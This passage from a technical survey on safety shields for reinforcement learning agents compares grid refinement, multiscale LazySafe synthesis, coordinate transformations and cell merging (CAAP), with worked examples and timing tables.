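Hamel-De le Court and colleagues avoid this trade-off by collecting their data in a simulator, where accidents do no harm. With such a simulator, a cautious shield is the better choice. Without one, somebody has to try the uncertain actions, and we don't know how many accidents that will cause.

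The 2026 experiments only partly answer this. In most tasks, agents with the adaptive shield had about as many accidents during training as agents whose shield used the true probabilities. But the second group presumably made the same unshielded random moves, so the comparison doesn't show how many accidents those moves caused.

With intervals, a designer could compute both the optimistic and the robust shield, and restrict random moves to the actions that the optimistic one allows instead of drawing them from the full list. If even the optimistic shield blocks an action, the data already suggest that it is dangerous, whereas if only the robust shield blocks it, there isn't enough evidence to tell. The paper doesn't test this approach, but it suggests favouring rarely tried actions, or starting with an optimistic shield and tightening it over time.

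*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* avoids part of the problem by assuming more about the environment. It assumes that the shield's designer knows the form of the equations of motion and that only some of their parameters are unknown. If a parameter such as a tyre's grip is the same everywhere, the agent can measure it in safe places, and the shield can then allow more actions in places the agent has never visited.

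## Keeping safe actions without a fine grid everywhere

A uniform fine grid has narrow cells everywhere, but they matter only where the set of safe actions changes. In most of the bouncing ball's grid, neighbouring cells allow the same actions, so much wider cells would work as well. A designer can use narrow cells only in some places, choose variables for which wide cells are good enough, or merge cells once the shield is finished.

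Most of the work on mixing cell widths comes from control engineering and concerns full controllers, which need only one safe action in each state. A shield has to list every safe action, so a method that lets a controller use fewer cells may still make a shield block some of them. Brorholt and colleagues developed their coordinate changes and merging algorithm for shields.

### Splitting only the mixed cells

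The point that moves along $[0,4)$ in steps of 0.4 shows how much local splitting can save. Suppose the designer starts with two cells of width 2 and, in each round, splits a cell only if a blocked move is safe from some points in the cell and dangerous from others. The designer then splits both cells in the first round and one cell at each end of the interval in every later round.

| Narrowest cell | Cells with local splitting | Cells on a uniform grid | Safe moves allowed |
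|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 56% |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 83% |
| 0.5 | 6 | 8 | 97% |
| 0.25 | 8 | 16 | 97% |
| 0.125 | 10 | 32 | 97% |
| 0.0625 | 12 | 64 | 99% |

In every row, the two partitions give the same shield. The shield blocks no safe moves in the wide middle cells, because both moves are safe from every point in them.

Refining only the boundary between safe and dangerous states helps less as the number of variables grows. With $d$ variables, the boundary is a surface of dimension $d-1$, so halving the cell width along it multiplies the number of cells there by about $2^{d-1}$. Halving the width everywhere multiplies the total by $2^d$. For the ball, which has two variables, the factor is 2 instead of 4, but with six variables it is still 32 instead of 64.

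With exact transitions, splitting a cell never removes an allowed action, so the designer can choose which cells to split by any rule without endangering safety. The rule could take rewards into account, since blocking a few safe moves in the wrong place can keep the agent from reaching its goal.

Research on learning efficiency already has rules of this kind. *Performance-Driven Environment Abstraction with Multi-Timescale Learning* (Guan, Maity and Tsiotras, 2026) groups states into the regions of a tree, and all states in a region share the same action probabilities. It splits or merges regions according to how much estimated action values differ between a region and its parts. *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (Rosas, 2026) refines a model as soon as the remaining learning error falls below the error that the model itself causes. Both methods aim at higher returns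 and give no safety guarantee. They would also need changes to work with a shield, because a shielded agent never tries the blocked actions and so has no direct estimate of their value.

### Several grids at once

*Safety Controller Synthesis for Switched Systems using Multi-scale Symbolic Models* (Camara, Girard and Gössler, 2011) uses a sequence of nested grids for systems that switch between a few modes, such as voltage converters. The finer grids cover only the area where the controller has to switch quickly. *Safety Controller Synthesis for Incrementally Stable Switched Systems Using Multiscale Symbolic Models* (Girard, Gössler and Mouelhi, 2016) computes the model piece by piece during the search and reports drastic savings compared with uniform grids.

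Both methods require incremental stability, which means that trajectories from different starting points converge under the same sequence of modes. Errors from rounding a state to a grid point then fade instead of adding up. The oscillator from the earlier sections lacks this property because its trajectories always stay the same distance apart. Incremental stability also allows a model without a grid. *Safety Synthesis for Incrementally Stable Switched Systems using Discretization-Free Multi-Resolution Abstractions* uses sequences of modes as abstract states, with longer sequences where the model needs more precision.

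Hsu and colleagues don't assume stability, and their method also allows for outside disturbances. As described earlier, each of their grids has cells twice as wide as the next finer one and holds each action for twice as long. Their algorithm, LazySafe, works in rounds:

1. Start with all cells of the finest grid that lie inside the safe set. These are the remaining cells.
2. On the coarsest grid, take every cell that consists entirely of remaining cells and compute its transitions. Keep it if some action is certain to end among the remaining cells, and mark the fine cells inside it as saved for this round.
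3. On the next finer grid, compute transitions only for cells that are not yet saved, and apply the same test. Continue in this way down to the finest grid.
4. Discard the fine cells that no grid has saved.
5. If step 4 discarded anything, start a new round from the coarsest grid with the smaller set. Otherwise stop.

A coarse cell that fails the test in step 2 is tested again on the finer grids. If every fine cell inside it passes, the whole area still counts as safe in the next round, so neighbouring coarse cells can have arrows into it. The older method finished the elimination on each grid separately, so it eliminated these neighbours.

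Hsu and colleagues prove that the resulting controller is safe at the moments when it acts, and that it covers every state that a controller computed on the finest grid alone would cover. For safety between decisions, they assume that the time steps are too short for the system to jump over an obstacle.

### What the lazy algorithm saves

The algorithm saves time because it never computes some of the transitions. If it computed all transitions on all grids in advance, it would always be slower than the ordinary procedure on the finest grid, as Hsu and colleagues acknowledge in their second paper.

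For the voltage converter, the safe set is a square with sides of 0.4. The finest of six grids covers it with 640,000 cells and the coarsest with 625. LazySafe was much faster than SCOTS, a single-grid tool, when it used many grids, but slightly slower when it used only one, because of its extra bookkeeping. On a second problem, where the state circles the origin and the controller adjusts the radius to avoid obstacles, LazySafe took half as long as the older method with several grids.

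The second paper gives more detailed times for a vehicle that must reach a target without hitting obstacles. The vehicle's state is two coordinates and a heading, and disturbances push it off course. The table compares a single grid, three grids computed in advance, and three grids with transitions computed only when needed.

| Time in seconds | Single grid | Three grids in advance | Three grids, lazy |
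|---|---|---|---|
| Computing transitions | 2,590 | 2,628 | 588 |
| Finding the controller | 818 | 73 | 21 |
| Total | 3,408 | 2,701 | 609 |

The lazy version took less than a fifth as long as the single grid. The advantage depends on how much of the floor is open. As the researchers added identical obstacles, the algorithm had to examine more of the finest grid. With 20 obstacles, it examined the entire finest grid and was slightly slower than the version that computed everything in advance.

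### Why a shield needs a different trigger

LazySafe's guarantee is about the states the controller covers. It doesn't extend to how many actions are safe in each state, so a shield built from the same cells could block many safe actions.

In the moving point example, suppose the designer uses grids of width 4, 2, 1 and 0.5, and a move covers 0.4 on all of them. The single cell of width 4 fails because no move is safe from all its points. At width 2, each of the two cells has a safe move, so the algorithm saves both. It then has nothing left to examine on the finer grids and stops after one round. This result is enough for a controller, but a shield on the same cells allows only 56% of the safe moves, and an agent that starts at 0.2 never reaches a goal at 3.5.

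LazySafe goes to a finer grid only when a cell has no safe action. A shield would need a finer grid whenever a cell blocks an action that is safe from some points in that cell, as in the splitting example above. This would require more fine cells, so the savings for shields would probably be smaller than those measured.

The longer time steps on coarse grids also limit how often a learning agent can choose an action. In the converter experiment, each action lasts 0.0625 time units on the finest of six grids and 2 on the coarsest, so an agent in one of the coarsest cells would make one decision in the time it could make 32 on the finest grid. Hsu and colleagues lengthen the steps on coarser grids to reduce self-loops, because a short step in a wide cell often leaves the system in the same cell.

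Other methods split cells in place. Hsu and colleagues describe one by Nilsson and co-workers that picks an action and splits the neighbouring cells it can reach. They say it has the same weakness for safety problems as the older method with several grids.

For some systems, no amount of splitting helps, and a designer has to change the axes instead. The geometric argument that ruled out a fine grid for the oscillator applies to rectangles of any size, so it also rules out mixed grids.

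### Finding successors in new coordinates

Brorholt and colleagues lay the grid over transformed variables. For the oscillator they use polar coordinates, which describe a point in the plane by its angle $\theta$ and its distance $r$ from the centre:

$$f(x,y) = \big(\operatorname{atan2}(y,x),\ \sqrt{x^2+y^2}\big), \qquad f^{-1}(\theta,r) = (r\cos\theta,\ r\sin\theta).$$

Here $\operatorname{atan2}$ gives the angle of the point $(x,y)$. The equations of motion still use $x$ and $y$, so the successors of a cell take three steps to compute. Take the cell with angles from 0 to 0.5 and distances from 1 to 1.25:

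1. The inverse map $f^{-1}$ turns the cell into a piece of a ring in the plane.
2. The system moves every point of this piece by one time step, which turns it clockwise by 1.2 radians.
3. The map $f$ turns the result back into polar coordinates. The angles now run from −1.2 to −0.7, and the distances still run from 1 to 1.25.

The model then has an arrow to every cell that overlaps the result. All of these cells lie in the same row of distances.

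The shield is also sound in the original coordinates. Suppose $f(s)$ lies in a safe cell for some real state $s$, and an allowed action leads from $s$ to $s'$. The computation above starts from all real states that $f$ maps into that cell, including $s$, so the model has an arrow from the cell of $f(s)$ to the cell of $f(s')$. All arrows of an allowed action end in safe cells, so $f(s')$ is also in a safe cell, and the same reasoning applies to the next step.

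This argument holds for any map $f$, as long as the elimination procedure starts only from cells whose real states are all safe. A badly chosen map makes the shield block more actions, but the shield remains safe. While the agent runs, the shield only has to compute $f(s)$ and look up the cell, so the agent can keep learning in the original coordinates.

### Why a conserved quantity makes a good axis

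On the square grid, the oscillator's point drifts towards the obstacle because the opponent in the game can pick a slightly closer point in the cell at every step. In polar coordinates the opponent can still pick any distance within the cell, but the rotation doesn't change the distance, so the point stays in its row and the error never exceeds the height of that row. The edge of the disc obstacle also runs along the rows, so the shield loses at most one row of safe states around it, and none if the edge falls on a cell boundary.

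Brorholt and colleagues therefore look for an invariant, a quantity that the motion leaves unchanged, and use it as one of the grid's axes. An action that changes the invariant should change it by at least one row. Otherwise the opponent can cancel the action by picking a point from which it stays in the same row.

The three case studies gave these savings:

| System | Transformed axes | Cells before | Cells after | Time before | Time after |
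|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite | angle, distance from the centre | 176,400 | 27,300 | 2 min 41 s | 10 s |
| Bouncing ball | energy, velocity | 520,000 | 650 | 19 min | 1.3 s |
| Cart-pole | angle, corrected angular velocity | 900 | 400 | 0.51 s | 0.24 s |

The researchers matched the two grids in each pair by eye, so the cell counts show only roughly how much a good choice of axes saves.

### The satellite's distance and the ball's energy

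On the satellite, the transformed shield has fewer cells and is more accurate. The unsafe area now fits the central obstacle closely instead of including a wide safe area around it.

The savings are smaller for the other obstacles because they don't surround the centre. The satellite flies towards them and has to dodge, but each move in or out changes its distance from the centre by only 1%. If it is at distance 1 and an obstacle ahead extends to 1.2, it needs 19 outward moves to get past and turns by almost a radian in the meantime. Each obstacle therefore has a long stretch of states behind it in which the satellite is no longer allowed to fly ahead.

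The shield can follow the dodge only if the rows are narrow. At distance 1, an outward move adds only 0.01 to the distance. If a row is wider than that, the opponent can always pick a point from which the satellite stays in the row, so the model contains a run in which the satellite moves outwards forever without leaving it. This probably explains why Brorholt and colleagues still needed a fairly fine grid for the tails, and why the satellite's cell count fell only by a factor of 6.5.

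The ball's energy is a much better axis. It stays the same in free flight, and hits and bounces change it by large amounts. A later version of the grid has 25 rows of 4 joules each, covering energies from 0 to 100 joules, and 26 columns covering velocities from −13 to 13 metres per second. In the earlier example of a ball rising at 5 metres per second, a hit adds at least about 24 joules, or almost six rows, which is too much for the opponent to cancel.

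These cells are much larger than those of the original grid. For example, the cell with an energy between 88 and 92 joules and an upward velocity between 12 and 13 metres per second contains heights from about 0.4 to 2 metres. A cell this large works because it is a curved strip that follows the ball's path. About 28% of the grid's area covers impossible combinations, in which the energy is too small for the velocity and the height would be negative. The successor computation ignores these combinations.

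The reported drop from 19 minutes to 1.3 seconds probably overstates the speedup for the grid in the table, because the 19 minutes come from the 2023 run with 3.6 million cells. Compared with the run on 900,000 cells, the speedup would be about a hundredfold. Brorholt and colleagues also report times from a single program, their tool Uppaal Coshy, which took 218 seconds for 1.43 million cells in the original coordinates and 5 seconds for 1,300 cells in the transformed ones, a factor of 44. The ball's energy is still by far the most effective choice of axis in their experiments.

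### Fitting a transformation to a failed shield

Designing the ball's shield requires knowing about mechanical energy, and designing the satellite's shield requires knowing that its orbits are circles. For the cart-pole, Brorholt and colleagues knew of no useful invariant. They used the failed shield computation on the grid of 20 by 20 cells.

1. They stopped the elimination procedure after three steps, when the decision boundaries, the lines where the allowed actions change, had roughly the right shape.
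2. For each angle $\theta$, they took the midpoint between the upper and lower decision boundaries for the angular velocity $\omega$. The two boundaries are symmetric, so the midpoints form a curve through the middle of the safe region.
3. They fitted a polynomial to these midpoints by least squares: $p(\theta) = -141.6953\,\theta^3 - 4.5508\,\theta$.
4. They replaced the angular velocity by its distance from this curve, $z = \omega - p(\theta)$, and ran the full procedure on a new grid of 20 by 20 cells.

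The curve gives the speed at which the pole should be turning back at each angle. At the edge of the permitted range, about 0.21 radians, the midpoint is −2.3 radians per second, so a pole that leans far to one side has to be swinging quickly towards the other. The safe region is no longer slanted in the new coordinates, and the same number of cells that had produced an empty shield now produces a usable one.

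Safety doesn't depend on the three-step result, which only supplies the shape for fitting the polynomial. The final shield comes from a complete elimination, and the soundness argument holds for any polynomial, so a poor fit would only make the shield stricter. The transformation can always be inverted, since $\omega = z + p(\theta)$.

The saving is small, since even the shield in the original coordinates takes only about half a second to compute. The method also needs a coarse grid whose boundaries have the right shape after a few steps, and a safe region that a single curve can straighten. Brorholt and colleagues plan to generalize the method but have not yet examined how well it works on other systems.

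### What the inverse map requires

Computing successors requires $f^{-1}$ as well as $f$. If several real states have the same transformed state, the computation has to follow all of them, which adds arrows and makes the shield stricter. Brorholt and colleagues allow such maps but recommend one-to-one maps for this reason. For example, energy and height don't determine the ball's direction, and the shield computed from them is empty.

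Even a one-to-one map turns a rectangular cell into a curved set of real states. Sampling avoids this difficulty by mapping individual points back to real states, simulating them and mapping the results forward. Uppaal Coshy can do this if the user adds both mapping functions to the model. Like sampling in general, the method can miss transitions.

A designer who wants a strict guarantee has to enclose the curved set, and tools such as JuliaReach mostly use convex sets. A piece of a ring is not convex, so a convex enclosure would include states outside the cell and could add arrows. The 2024 paper notes that its approach also works with set-based methods, but its experiments use sampling, so they don't show how much of the saving would remain with a guaranteed computation.

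### Merging cells after the computation

A designer who can afford to compute a fine grid once may still be unable to store it on a small device. The CAAP algorithm (Coarsify Axis-Aligned Partitionings), which Brorholt and colleagues published with Uppaal Coshy, reduces the size of a finished shield without changing any of its decisions. It joins neighbouring cells into larger rectangles, called regions, as long as three rules hold:

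- All cells in a region allow exactly the same actions.
- Regions don't overlap.
- A new region doesn't cut an existing block in such a way that the rest of the block is no longer a rectangle.

The third rule matters when the algorithm starts from a partition whose blocks already have different sizes. On a uniform grid, a region always grows by whole cells, so it never cuts through one.

The algorithm starts with a block that no finished region covers, preferring low positions. It picks a direction at random and extends the block's upper edge by one step. If this breaks one of the first two rules, the algorithm undoes the step and stops trying that direction. If it breaks the third rule, the algorithm tries to extend the region further until the region contains the whole block that the step cut. When no direction is left, the region is finished and the next one begins. Finally, the algorithm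 turns the regions into a decision tree, which finds the allowed actions by a series of comparisons such as "is the velocity below 3?".

For the moving point on a grid of 64 cells, the result is three regions. The shield allows only right moves below 0.4375, only left moves from 3.5625 upwards, and both in between. It still allows 99% of the safe moves.

Brorholt and colleagues measured the reductions on four systems, including the random walk, in which a player races against the clock.

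| System | Cells | Regions | Time to compute the shield | Time to merge cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball | 1,430,000 | 2,972 | 218 s | 53 s |
| Converter | 136,800 | 571 | 1,430 s | 21 s |
| Random walk | 40,000 | 60 | 82 s | 1.5 s |
| Water tank | 168 | 24 | 0.1 s | 0.1 s |

The ball's figure looks somewhat better than it should, because a single rectangle can cover the half of its cells in which the ball has stopped. The other 715,000 cells still reduce to about 3,000 regions.

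Merging also works on a transformed grid, where it reduces the ball's 1,300 cells in energy and velocity to 79 regions. In the 2024 paper, the researchers used an earlier reduction technique to turn their shields into decision trees. The number of nodes (comparisons plus final answers) fell from 4,913 in the original coordinates to 544 in the transformed ones for the satellite, from 940 to 49 for the ball, and from 99 to 32 for the cart-pole. Good axes therefore help even after merging, because boundaries that run parallel to the axes need fewer rectangles.

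CAAP keeps every allowed action. *Low-complexity switching controllers for safety using symbolic models* also reduces the memory for a safety controller, partly by using the freedom to choose among several safe actions. A controller can drop all but one of those actions, but a shield that did so would block safe actions again.

### How few cells would have been enough

CAAP saves no computing time because it needs the finished fine-grid shield. But its results show how few cells a shield would need if the designer knew where to put them.

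Suppose the designer uses the regions as the cells of a new model, with an arrow between two regions wherever there was an arrow between their cells. If the shield allows an action in a region, it allows the action in every cell of that region, so all the action's arrows end in safe cells, and thus in safe regions. The elimination procedure on the new model therefore keeps every safe region with all its allowed actions. It can't allow any others, because a coarser model never allows more than a finer one with the same transitions.

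The ball's shield needs only 2,972 rectangles to allow everything that the uniform grid's 1.43 million cells allow. The grid is hundreds of times larger because nobody knows in advance where the boundaries lie. A method that found the boundaries by splitting cells could get much closer to 2,972, although it would also have to examine the cells it later splits.

None of these methods stops the number of cells from growing with the number of variables. Splitting still has to cover a boundary of $d-1$ dimensions with narrow cells, and CAAP starts from the full grid. The transformations in the case studies replace two variables with two others, but a transformation could also drop a variable if safety didn't depend on it. The oscillator would need only the distance from the centre. The satellite also needs the angle because its other obstacles lie at particular angles.

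Some problems can be divided into parts instead. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* computes a separate shield for each part of a large finite model, such as each quarter of a map. Each part also includes the states just outside it that the agent can reach in one step, so that its shield can check moves across the border. The paper reports that this method allowed safe learning in environments a hundred times larger than earlier model-based methods could handle. Its models are finite from the start, so this result doesn't show how well the method would work on grids over continuous variables.

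Brorholt and colleagues suggest combining their transformations with several grid widths and with transitions computed only when needed. They also suggest using a family of transformations when no single one fits the whole system.
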